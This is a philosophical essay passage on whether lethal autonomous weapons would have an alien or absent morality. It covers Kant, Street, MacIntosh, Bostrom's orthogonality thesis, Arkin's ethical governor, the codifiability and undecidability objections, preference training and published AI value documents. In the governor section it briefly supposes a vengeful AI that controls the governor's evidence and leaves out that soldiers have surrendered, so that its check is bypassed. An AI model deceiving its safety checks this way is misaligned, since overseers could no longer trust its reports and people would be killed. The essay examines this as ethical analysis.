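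The argument is stronger when it is about suffering. A being that has never felt pain could know all the medical facts about burns without knowing what being burned is like, and so might give civilians' suffering too little weight. But knowing what pain is like doesn't make people agree on how much weight to give it, since the academics who disagreed so widely about proportionality were all mortal and presumably able to suffer.

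### Kant on rational beings

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), denied that morality depends on human nature. He wrote that the command not to lie binds all rational beings, not only humans. In his view, a moral law must hold with absolute necessity, and facts about one species' feelings could not make it necessary. Human inclinations might explain how people tend to act without obliging them to act that way.

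Kant thought that every rational being should act only on principles it could will everyone to follow, and should never treat humanity, in itself or in anyone else, merely as a means. He used "humanity" to mean rational nature, so the second rule would bind and protect a rational Martian.

In Sparrow's case, the AI may have bombed the surrendering soldiers to frighten the enemy troops looking on. Kant's rule forbids this because it uses the soldiers merely as a means of influencing other people. Anyone who understands the difference between a person and a tool can follow this reasoning, even if the sight of dead soldiers does not upset them.

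If Kant is right, the second premise is false, because the criteria for killing would rest on reason and not on anything specifically human. The third premise could still be true, because being bound by the moral law does not guarantee good behaviour. Humans are bound by it, and Kant says their inclinations often lead them to break it. It is also unclear whether an AI would be a rational being in Kant's sense, which requires a will that can guide itself by its own idea of a law. Skill at planning air strikes does not show that a machine has such a will.

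Kant's principles also leave many questions unanswered. He accepted that applying moral laws takes judgment sharpened by experience. A rational Martian, for example, would have to learn how to recognize a surrender before it could respect one. The principles seem to forbid terror bombing, but they don't determine how many civilians an attacker may knowingly endanger to destroy a rocket launcher.

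### Whether able reasoners would converge

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels or believes about them. If they are right, capable reasoners who start with different views might come to agree about morality. An intelligent AI might then discover that killing prisoners is wrong, much as it would discover a mathematical theorem.

Street argues against this kind of realism. She says realists must explain how evolution is related to moral truth. If there is no relation, people could have reached the truth only by luck, like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could instead say that evolution led us to the truth because knowing it helped our ancestors survive. But Street thinks a simpler explanation is that people who valued their children protected them and so had more descendants, whether or not the value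 judgment was true.

Realists have replied in different ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts against its three main objections. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have one acceptable answer to Street if a particular moral claim is true, and another if it is false. He concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced about moral knowledge.

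Even if these replies succeed, an AI might not come to share our morality. Street quotes Derek Parfit's suggestion that natural selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured giraffes for their long necks. If so, our ability to recognise moral truths is a product of our evolution, and a machine would have to acquire it in some other way.

Agreement among humans is also weak evidence of what machines would conclude. If people everywhere came to think that killing prisoners is wrong, they might have discovered a moral fact or just started from similar evolved values. If a mind with a completely different history reached the same conclusion, that would be stronger evidence of a moral fact.

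### MacIntosh on law, morality and caring

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, is much more optimistic about machines. He argues that a large part of being moral is disciplining oneself to follow rules, and that machines could be better at this than humans, who do it badly because they are biased, tired and weak-willed. He also points out that people divide moral work between them. Legislators make laws, judges interpret them and police officers enforce them, and none of these people needs to be wise about everything. A machine, too, would need only enough moral competence for its own job. On this view, a weapon might need to recognise surrender but not to judge whether the war was just.

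MacIntosh also thinks that people are converging on moral truths. He expects the main moral theories to agree about most conduct, and hopes that a "Theory of Moral Everything" will eventually unify our plausible intuitions. As evidence of growing agreement, he mentions the balance that modern states have struck between free markets and welfare. But that balance is weak evidence of agreement about killing, and Bellaby observes that Kant's ethics, utilitarianism and the just war tradition produce very different criteria for political violence.

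MacIntosh thinks machines could follow moral rules, but he sets a high standard for what he calls a full moral agent. It must be able to choose acts because they are right, justify its choices and answer objections to them, learn from its mistakes, and have ends of its own. He considers whether it must also be able to suffer, and suggests it may be enough for a machine to become less likely to adopt a goal the more that goal would obstruct other people's goals. This disposition could have the same effect as sympathy, and he thinks programmers could create it without working out how to give a machine feelings.

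But MacIntosh ends up doubting that this would be enough. If a robot judges something to be good but doesn't care whether it happens, he says, its judgment is "merely information". He concludes that a full moral agent "must care", but this doesn't mean it must be human. He thinks engineers might one day build machines that care, although he worries that such machines would have interests of their own and might claim votes and resources.

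The two parts of his paper are hard to reconcile. He says we can responsibly use a robot with only enough morality for a particular task. But he also says a device that could affect people's welfare should choose its own behaviour only if it can do the right things for the right reasons, and that this requires full moral agency. An autonomous weapon chooses whom to attack, so by the stricter standard it would have to care about the people it might kill.

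### What the orthogonality thesis supports

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom imagines a highly intelligent AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

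The orthogonality thesis rests on the idea that skill at finding means to an end works for any end. A chess program that is good at finding winning moves could, with a small change, use the same search to find losing ones. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis and argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

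The thesis could be true even if moral facts exist. Bostrom borrows an example from Parfit about a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an AI might be extremely good at achieving its goals but lack whatever ability a fully rational being would use to recognise moral facts. Greater intelligence might therefore only make Sidgwick's superior bee better at killing its brothers.

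The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal in a single agent. It follows that some possible AIs would have goals we would find monstrous. But the third premise is about every possible AI, and the thesis gives a reason to doubt it. A highly intelligent AI could also have the goal of acting on humane moral standards, unless that goal is one of the few exceptions that "almost any" allows, and Bostrom does not list it as one.

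He does warn that although the thesis allows a superintelligent system to have a goal that respects humans, it does not imply that developers who knew how to build such a system could easily give it that goal. In 2012 he thought a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values. If he was right, that is a good reason to worry about AI, but the claim is about engineering and does not follow from the thesis.

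Whether an AI is likely to have humane values depends on how developers build it and how well their methods work. Someone might argue that an AI would almost certainly have different values because humane ones are a tiny fraction of all possible values, but this argument would be strong only if developers picked an AI's values at random.

### From "not human" to "different morality"

The same value can have different origins. An adult convert, for example, can share the moral beliefs of someone who grew up in the faith. MacIntosh notes that parents teach children some goals, while others depend on the children's genes and experiences. He thinks developers could do something similar with robots.

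But origins can be good evidence about content. If lions developed human intelligence without any contact with us, Street's account would give us good reason to expect them to have different values. The inference is much weaker if the new mind learns from us, as language models do. Developers train them on text that includes laws, prayers, war memoirs, apologies and arguments about who deserved to die, so they are not formed independently of human values.

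Bostrom considered a more direct kind of inheritance, creating a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail. He thought the copy might inherit the person's motives, but that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Text is a much less complete record of a person than a brain is, so inheriting motives through text leaves more room for error.

It's also not obvious that we should want machines to inherit human values. Nayef Al-Rodhan (2020), in *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare*, describes human nature as emotional, amoral and egoistic. He means partly that people are born with a strong drive to survive but no fixed moral compass. He asks whose morality a robot would acquire if it learned from people. A robot that learned egoism might become less willing to sacrifice itself, and so less likely to hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot.

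The phrase "different from human morality" also lacks a clear meaning because humans disagree so much about morality, as Walzer and McMahan do. An AI's values could fall within the human range and still be unacceptable, since that range includes a taste for revenge.

### Talking about value and having values

A defender of the third premise could reply that it is possible to learn how people talk about value without valuing anything. An anthropologist studying a violent cult could learn to predict exactly whom its members would kill without wanting to kill those people herself. A language model might likewise predict our moral judgments without sharing our values.

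Human writing also contains many moralities. A system that has learned from it may be able to write both a lawyer's argument for sparing prisoners and an extremist's argument for shooting them. Something other than the text, such as further training, has to determine which morality would guide the system if it controlled a weapon.

The reply therefore shows that learning from our writing is not enough to make a machine share our values, but it does not show that a machine could never value anything. We usually judge whether a person values honesty by whether she tells the truth when lying would benefit her, when nobody is checking, and in situations she has not faced before. Researchers could look for the same pattern in a machine, which would be better evidence of its values than its answers to moral questions. Some philosophers would say that real valuing also requires consciousness, in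 which case behaviour alone would not be enough.

Even if the reply is right, it suggests that a machine would have no core morality rather than an alien one. The anthropologist is much like the judge who applies a statute she thinks is mistaken. But in a case the cult had never considered, the anthropologist could not fall back on asking herself what she would want to do.

### Emotion in war

Al-Rodhan argues that emotion is deeply involved in moral judgment. He cites the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that helps regulate emotion when people make moral decisions. People with damage to this area are more likely to give utilitarian answers to difficult dilemmas, choosing whatever produces the best overall result. He also describes the view that compassion and empathy are irreplaceable in war because they can change what a soldier does, and he doubts that robots could take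 over complex military tasks, especially in cities.

The evidence from brain damage shows how humans make moral judgments, but not that every moral judge must work the same way. The patients also still make moral judgments, some of which many healthy people would defend. In the earlier example of the rocket launcher beside an apartment building, striking at once meant fewer expected deaths overall, but more among the residents. A person with this kind of brain damage might be more likely to approve the immediate strike, but a utilitarian philosopher would be too.

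Arkin sees emotion mainly as a danger. He argues that fear, anger and the desire for revenge lead soldiers to commit atrocities, and that a robot could be designed without them. In the US Army study he cites, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating non-combatants. This doesn't prove that anger was the cause, because heavy fighting could both make soldiers angrier and give them more opportunities to mistreat people.

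MacIntosh gives an example that supports Arkin. Suppose an outside power wants to help one side in a civil war, but fears that its allies would use any weapons it sent them to take revenge on the other side. It might save lives by instead sending autonomous weapons it has programmed itself. This assumes that the outside power is fairer than its allies. MacIntosh thinks that some jobs, such as caring for the dying, call for real compassion, but that when a killing is necessary, it may be better for the killer to feel nothing.

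The My Lai massacre of 1968 gives some support to both sides. The American soldiers who murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers had recently lost comrades to mines and booby traps, and some of them wanted revenge. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, was horrified by what he saw, so he landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. A machine without emotions would not have wanted revenge, but it would not have been horrified either. Unless it had some other reason to protect the villagers, it might have followed an order to kill them.

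Arkin and Al-Rodhan could therefore both be right about humans. A designer might try to leave out anger and fear while giving a machine something that functions like compassion, such as the disposition MacIntosh describes. Humans can't choose their emotions this way, and Al-Rodhan's evidence suggests that human emotion is closely tied to learning and decision-making in general. But that evidence is about the human brain, and a machine might not have the same limitation.

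## Writing the criteria into a machine as rules

The fourth premise of the argument from alien morality is that machine ethics cannot give a machine the morality it lacks. The most direct way to try to supply that morality is the top-down method, in which a designer chooses a moral theory or code, expresses it as constraints that a computer can evaluate, and makes the machine check each act against them before performing it. If this worked, the machine would need a correct list of rules and a reliable way to apply them, but not human feelings or a human past.

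The philosopher James Moor (2006) distinguished machines with safety built into their design, such as cash machines and autopilots, from machines that represent ethical principles and reason about them. The top-down method aims to build the second kind. A gun turret with a steel stop that keeps it from swinging towards a hospital has only built-in safety, whereas a turret that stores a rule against attacking hospitals and identifies the building ahead as a hospital reasons about a principle.

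Choosing the moral theory is already contentious. Josiah Della Foresta (2020) argues that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, is the most plausible basis for a machine ethic. But whoever chooses the theory also decides some of the cases, such as whether to strike the rocket launcher beside the apartment building at once or wait. Ronald Arkin avoided the choice by starting from the laws of war and rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may or must use force.

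### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype that they built with US Army funding. They took the name from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within safe limits. The software sits between the part of a robot that chooses actions and the parts that carry them out. It does not look for people to attack. It lets a proposed attack through, changes how the robot carries it out, or stops it. The steps are:

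1. **Proposed action.** The robot's control system proposes an attack. The governor considers it only if a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. **Evidence.** The software turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The robot must also be sure enough of what the target is, and people set the required level of certainty for each mission.
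3. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the statements with a list of forbidden attacks. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. **Obligations.** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. If none does, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids it to shoot.
5. **Collateral damage.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that will destroy the target with the least harm. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.
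6. **Permission or suppression.** The robot either fires with the chosen weapon or carries on with its mission. After a suppression, the governor reports which constraint was responsible.

A long-term memory stores the laws of war, and nobody can alter it without two-key permission. A short-term memory stores the rules of engagement for a particular mission.

This design mixes two kinds of moral theory. The prohibitions are absolute, so no military benefit can outweigh them, but the fifth step adds up expected damage and deaths in what the designers call a utilitarian manner. When a prohibition conflicts with an obligation, the prohibition always takes precedence and the robot holds fire. Holding fire is usually the safer error, but it can lead to serious harm, as it probably would for the town in the rocket launcher example.

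The governor would stop Sparrow's aircraft from bombing the men who have surrendered. Its program reclassifies surrendered targets as non-combatants and calls friendly forces to take them prisoner. It does not check motives, so it would block the bombing whether the aircraft wanted revenge or wanted to save the cost of guarding prisoners. A machine with terrible values could therefore still be held to the right decision, provided that the governor receives the information that the men have surrendered. If the vengeful AI also controlled the evidence, it could leave that information out.

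Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design.

### One engagement, step by step

The researchers tested the governor in a simulation. In one test, a pilotless aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The control system, which the researchers had set to attack every enemy it identified, proposes an attack.

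No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and one rule of engagement requires it: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." To choose how to attack, the governor uses statistics that the researchers invented for each weapon. These give a bomb a 90% chance of being effective against a small convoy, a Hellfire 20% and the aircraft's gun 2%. The governor rejects every release point from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It finds one that avoids damaging either and permits the attack, although anyone in the taxi may die.

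People had already made most of the moral decisions before the software began its search. The researchers rated the importance of targets in the area at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A table in the program allows low collateral damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage only at level 5. Their report describes the importance of these targets as "relatively low" in one place and "moderate" in another. In a real mission, that inconsistency could get people killed, because raising the convoy's rating from 2 to 3 would make medium damage acceptable.

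Someone also has to decide how many deaths count as "low". The researchers say their values are purely hypothetical, and respected experts differed tenfold on how many deaths are acceptable. A governor would apply its number more consistently than human officers do, but the number could still be wrong.

Another test shows how translating a rule into logic can change it. The aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because of a prohibition concerning cultural property. The written description of that prohibition forbids attacks *on* cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion or art. The logical formula is broader and forbids attacking any identified target *near* a cultural landmark. A programmer would still have to decide how close "near" is and whether a given graveyard is a landmark. In this test the extra breadth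 saved lives, but a formula narrower than the law would allow killings that the law forbids, and the governor would have no way to detect the error.

The computer scientist William Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, thinks Arkin's goal is impossible. He uses the logician A. N. Prior's argument that a formal system capturing all of moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and fact, a "God's eye view". The researchers he takes this argument from add that it may still be possible to formalise important parts of ethics for a specific context, but Fleischman replies that combat changes too fast to count as one.

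No soldier has a God's eye view either, so this standard would disqualify everyone. Fleischman's point about software that supplies false facts is stronger. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. He says one cause was that the ship's combat system reused a label that had recently belonged to a fighter coming in to land, which made the climbing airliner look like a descending fighter. A governor with flawless rules would have approved that attack if it had received the same false information.

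### Three difficulties in following the law

Arkin's constraints are short and self-contained. Kevin Schieman, a philosopher at the US Military Academy, argues in *LAWS and the Law* (2024) that the real laws of war are not. He accepts that machines that reliably obeyed the law might be much better than soldiers who break it. But he thinks people underestimate how hard the law is to obey, because they interpret rules so easily that they don't notice they are doing it.

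His first difficulty is that laws differ widely in kind. Some prescribe a specific act in specific circumstances, like a computer instruction. Others, such as "treat people with respect", are so general that they determine countless narrower rules. Laws may also forbid, require or merely permit an act. The governor represents them all as conditions that are either true or false, which works much better for a boundary on a map than for a duty to take care.

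The second difficulty is the meaning of words. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires forces operating at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that this rule could be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Ordinary use of the word also depends on social norms, which vary between communities. He compares this to teaching his son not to hit people. He means something closer to "never hit anyone unless they are physically harming you", but he can't state all the exceptions, and "unless it is strictly necessary" would make the rule vague again.

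Schieman's third difficulty, which he calls global reasoning, is that nobody can apply most laws one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, but a newcomer could not learn that from the sentence itself, and the accepted reading of a law can change over time. In his other example, the Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement in some counter-insurgency campaigns have let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, partly because the enemy also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Whether that strikes the right balance depends on why the emblem rule exists and on local conditions, which a governor that checked only for the emblem would not take into account.

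Military lawyers already do some of this interpreting in advance when they turn treaties into rules of engagement for a particular campaign. A programmer could start from those rules, as Arkin did. This helps most with the first two difficulties and less with cases the lawyers did not foresee. Schieman's vehicles suggest that even foreseen cases can be troubling. He does not consider any of the three difficulties insoluble, since humans have somehow solved them.

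### The codifiability objection

Schieman's argument is about how hard the engineering is. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make a stronger claim, that no machine could ever succeed. It concerns codifiability, the property of being fully expressible as rules that can be applied without further judgment. In outline:

1. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
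2. Machines can only follow rules.
3. Therefore machines cannot make moral judgments.

They support the first premise by citing John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. The rule "never fire on someone who has raised both hands", for example, needs an exception for signalling, because a man on a rooftop might be raising his hands to direct mortar fire. But he might be signalling to the mortar crew to stop. Anyone who understands the point of the rule can see what each new fact changes, even though nobody wrote the exceptions down beforehand.

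Some philosophers who defend moral theories hold this view too. Purves and colleagues note that John Stuart Mill thought human affairs were too complex for any rule of conduct to hold without exceptions, and that followers of Kant also think applying principles takes judgment. The governor's designers would therefore face the problem with almost any moral theory they adopted.

For the second premise they rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who doubted that a computer following formal rules could reproduce complex human behaviour. They leave open what moral judgment needs beyond rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom or the capacity for reflective equilibrium, but they think a programmed machine could have none of these. They admit that their premises could be false. If the premises are true, they hold for every future machine, however advanced.

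Purves and colleagues had narrow weapons systems in mind. They explain in a footnote that these could not play chess well, compete on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, diagnose an illness or pass for a human in conversation. Language models can now hold long conversations and suggest diagnoses, and they learned to do both from examples, without anyone programming in the rules.

The second premise looks much weaker for such systems, because "follow rules" can mean two things. Every digital computer follows rules in the sense that it executes instructions, which in a language model are mostly arithmetic. McDowell's argument concerns moral principles that someone could write down and apply, such as the rule about raised hands. A language model can execute its instructions without working through a list of such principles. The conclusion therefore does not follow, because the first premise is about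 moral codes and the second is clearly true only of computer instructions.

Purves and colleagues could repair the argument by claiming that no computation could amount to moral judgment. That is a much stronger claim, and the existence of unforeseen exceptions to moral codes does not support it. Computers have learned to recognise faces, for example, even though people cannot state the rules by which they themselves recognise a friend's face.

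The objection still counts against a machine that relies wholly on written rules. If McDowell is right, such a machine will sometimes err, and its designers cannot find all of those cases in advance. A machine that learns might handle some of them better, but it loses an advantage of the governor, whose prohibitions anyone can read. Schieman worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn only something close to the rule that attacking civilians is always illegal. He was thinking of a machine with no explicit representation of the law. A language model can state the rule in full, but that does not guarantee it will follow the rule.

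### Does the fault lie with machines or with morality?

The computer scientist Ognjen Arandjelović (2023), in *A case for "killer robots"*, gives a different answer to the objection, arguing that moral judgment resists codification because people are inconsistent. The same person judges similar cases differently, and different people disagree. On this view, no set of rules can capture human moral judgment because it is not a single coherent thing, and critics who hold this against machines demand more of them than of soldiers. He suspects these critics are really bothered that there is nobody to punish when a machine does wrong.

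Inconsistency explains part of the problem. No formula could match the experts' judgments about proportionality, because the experts contradict each other. But McDowell's point would apply even to a perfectly consistent judge. People might agree completely about whether to shoot the man on the rooftop in each version of the story and still be unable to write a rule that covers the next version.

Arandjelović also objects to the idea that no mechanism could interpret a rule. The brain obeys the laws of physics, he says, just as a boiling kettle does, so human interpretation must be mechanical. If he is right, at least one physical system already interprets rules, which is a serious problem for the claim that no machine could. But knowing that the brain is a physical system does not tell a programmer what to put in the governor's list.

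His charge of a double standard also has an answer. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons, points out that people designed the laws of war around human capacities and limitations. Critics can therefore doubt that machines fit those laws without believing that humans are especially good. A treaty can use the word "reasonable" because its drafters expected human readers to interpret it in roughly similar ways. This is a fair reason to be cautious about giving a machine the existing text. But it is also a reason to write more precise rules for machines, so it does not show that machines could never have acceptable ones.

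### Burri's reply

In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2018), Susanne Burri accepts more of the objection than Arandjelović does. She agrees that applying a moral principle always takes interpretation, but denies that the weapon has to do all of it. In a passage that Arandjelović quotes, she argues that it is enough for a conscientious commander to deploy the weapon only where it can identify "sufficient conditions for the morally permissible infliction of lethal harm".

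A sufficient condition guarantees that a killing is permissible, even if many permissible killings do not meet it. Suppose an army has confirmed that a strip of desert is empty of civilians, and enemy artillery then moves in and opens fire on a town. A weapon that attacks only guns firing from inside the strip needs no general theory of when killing is justified. It will not attack many lawful targets elsewhere, but that is a military disadvantage rather than a moral failing. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2015 paper, now similarly suggest that limiting where the weapons operate might soon overcome technical problems with distinction and proportionality. They leave codifiability out of their survey of the major objections of principle.

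How widely the reply applies depends on how long a condition stays sufficient. A family fleeing the fighting could enter the strip an hour after the army checked it, or the gunners could stop firing and wave a white cloth. The weapon must detect such changes, or the commander must limit its operation to a period in which they are very unlikely. That may be easy at sea, against warships far from other traffic, but in a city there may be no simple condition that stays sufficient for even a few minutes.

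Defenders of the argument from alien morality might also say that in Burri's cases the commander has made the lethal decision and the weapon only carries it out. That seems right if she already knows which gun crew will be there. If she knows only that any crew firing from the strip may be attacked, the weapon selects the people who die, which is what counts as a lethal decision in this argument. The weapon would then make lethal decisions by acceptable criteria without having any morality of its own. But it would do so only within limits set by a person with moral judgment, so Burri's reply does not show that a machine could set those limits.

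### The argument from undecidability

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) offers a mathematical proof that a machine cannot always make the right choice. In its example, a supposedly repentant saboteur has written the software for a railway switch. She hands over the complete source code, and a robot must decide whether to release her. The robot should keep her in custody if some input would make the software send a train into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. The problem has one right answer, the robot has all the information, and chance plays no part.

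The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. No algorithm can solve this for every program. Suppose an algorithm *A* could. A programmer could then write a program *D* that takes any program's code and uses *A* to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own code. If it would stop, *D* runs for ever, and if it would not, *D* stops. When *D* is run on its own code, it therefore stops if and only if it runs for ever. This is a contradiction, so *A* cannot exist.

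The next step is to build the halting problem into the railway switch's software. For any program *B* with a fixed input, one can write switch software that, on receiving a signal *n* characters long, runs the first *n* steps of *B*. If *B* has stopped by then, the software sends the train towards the workers; otherwise, it sends it to safety. Some signal will kill the workers if, and only if, *B* eventually stops. A robot that judged all such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Banning slow software would not help, because this software always finishes in time roughly proportional to the signal's length.

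Englert and colleagues give a military version in which terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some vehicle convoys. Drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the software, and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. Some drone will misjudge some program or never reach an answer about it.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't seem to count against machines in particular. Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about humans. People face the same limit if a computer could in principle reproduce human reasoning. Even if no computer could, it would not follow that people can tell whether any given program will stop. For example, a short program can search for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether that program will stop until somebody settles the conjecture. A human guard reading the saboteur's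 code by hand would probably do worse than the robot.

The story specifies the right choice in each case, and the robot fails because it can't establish a fact about some software, so the limit also has nothing to do with values. The theorem rules out a method that is correct for every possible program, but it doesn't show that failures would be common, and Englert and colleagues concede that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial. A drone that could not classify an autopilot could hold fire, as a careful soldier would. It would then let some malicious convoys through, but it would not kill anyone by mistake because of the theorem.

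The theorem also has a more practical consequence for weapons inspectors, because it means no general procedure can determine, for every possible control program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. Englert and colleagues, who would prefer that nobody build these weapons, recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. Checking such a proof is routine, even though no method can find one for every program. Arkin's design makes the task easier still, because the governor only has to compare each proposed attack with a finite list of prohibitions, a comparison that always ends, and doesn't have to predict what the control system will do. Inspectors could concentrate on proving that this small program works and that no attack can bypass it. Someone would still have to write the specification, including what counts as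 a surrender.

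## Training a machine to hold human values

A designer who can't write down the criteria for killing might let a machine learn them from examples. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen describe this bottom-up method alongside the top-down one in *Moral Machines* (2009). Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare it with teaching a computer to recognise cats. An engineer shows a neural network, a program that learns from examples, many situations that people have labelled right or wrong, and the network has to find what the situations under each label have in common. The labels could come from experts or from a large crowd. Formosa and Ryan answer critics who doubt that anyone can put ethics into computational form by arguing that nobody can fully state how to play the board game Go well either, yet programs have learned to play it expertly.

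A program learning Go can be trained on whether it won each game. No comparable result shows whether the deaths at an enemy headquarters were excessive, so a machine can learn to assess them only from people's judgments. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields such as mathematics, where success is objective, but does not determine which trade-offs a model should make in ethics.

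Wallach and Allen thought a hybrid of the two methods was the most promising. Arkin's fuller design is a cautious hybrid. It combines the fixed prohibitions with a module that learns from the results of the robot's actions but can only make the constraints stricter.

### Howard's moral learners

The philosopher Don Howard would give learning a much larger role. He accepts that no programmer can write a rule for every contingency. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* proposes that a machine should have Arkin's rules but also learn habits of moral response, much as a child does from the adults who raise it. Howard takes the idea from virtue ethics. A well brought-up person who sees a wounded enemy reaching for a water bottle relies on what she has learned to notice, not on a list of rules.

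Arkin objects that because a neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers, it cannot reconstruct the steps that led to a choice, and its operator cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard replies that human beings are unpredictable too, and that the justifications they give under questioning are made up afterwards, so he sees no reason to demand more of robots.

This reply is partly right, but an officer who cannot see inside a soldier's head still has a lifetime's experience of how people behave, and nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of machine. An army can also copy one trained machine ten thousand times. If that machine has learned to mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle, every copy would make the same error, whereas a soldier's error would be limited to his own posting. However, engineers who find the error can correct it in every copy.

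### How developers train a language model

Howard was writing about weapons that did not exist. Developers of language models have since applied the bottom-up method in stages and on a huge scale, though for chatbots and office work rather than war.

The model first learns to predict text. Given "The men had thrown down their rifles, so the lieutenant told his platoon to", it estimates how likely each word is to come next, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After many billions of adjustments, the model has learned a great deal about what people think of shooting prisoners, but it can also continue the sentence as a war criminal would.

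The next stage narrows the range of voices. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers use the comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a one-point lead for A predicts that about 73% will choose A. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI models to compare answers.

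The formula can capture a disagreement among raters that doesn't appear in the finished model's recommendations. Suppose 60% of raters would strike the rocket launcher beside the apartment building at once and 40% would wait an hour. "Strike" would score only about 0.4 points higher than "wait". If the developers trained the language model only to raise its score, it would recommend striking every time, despite the 40% who would wait. In practice, developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

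More recently, some developers have added a written statement of the values that the model should have. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its statement a constitution, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data (training text written by AI models) and to rank responses.

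### What the two documents say about killing

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* for Claude itself to read. The text uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because Anthropic expects Claude, having learned from human writing, to reason with human concepts by default. Anthropic is therefore betting against the third premise of the argument from alien morality, that an AI's core morality would be different from ours or absent.

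Claude had struggled to apply its earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), which gave Anthropic a practical reason to move away from bare instructions. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic argues that explaining its reasons thoroughly makes training more likely to produce good values. A model given only a rule to refuse a certain request, without the reason for it, has no basis for deciding how to handle a slightly different one.

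Some rules remain absolute. Azar mentions a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons, and Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. Both rules are about death on an enormous scale, and neither would stop Sparrow's aircraft from bombing a column of surrendering soldiers. A model in its place would have to rely on the values and judgment that the rest of the constitution is meant to teach.

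A machine that makes lethal decisions might not have been taught human values. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its mainline, general-access models and says that some models it builds for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A model that chose targets would be highly specialised, so it might be one of these. Anthropic and the Pentagon have also fought in court after a dispute over the use of Claude in autonomous weapons.

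OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly take consequential actions, and so need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revised Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm requires the model both to respect firm safety boundaries and to take account of the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

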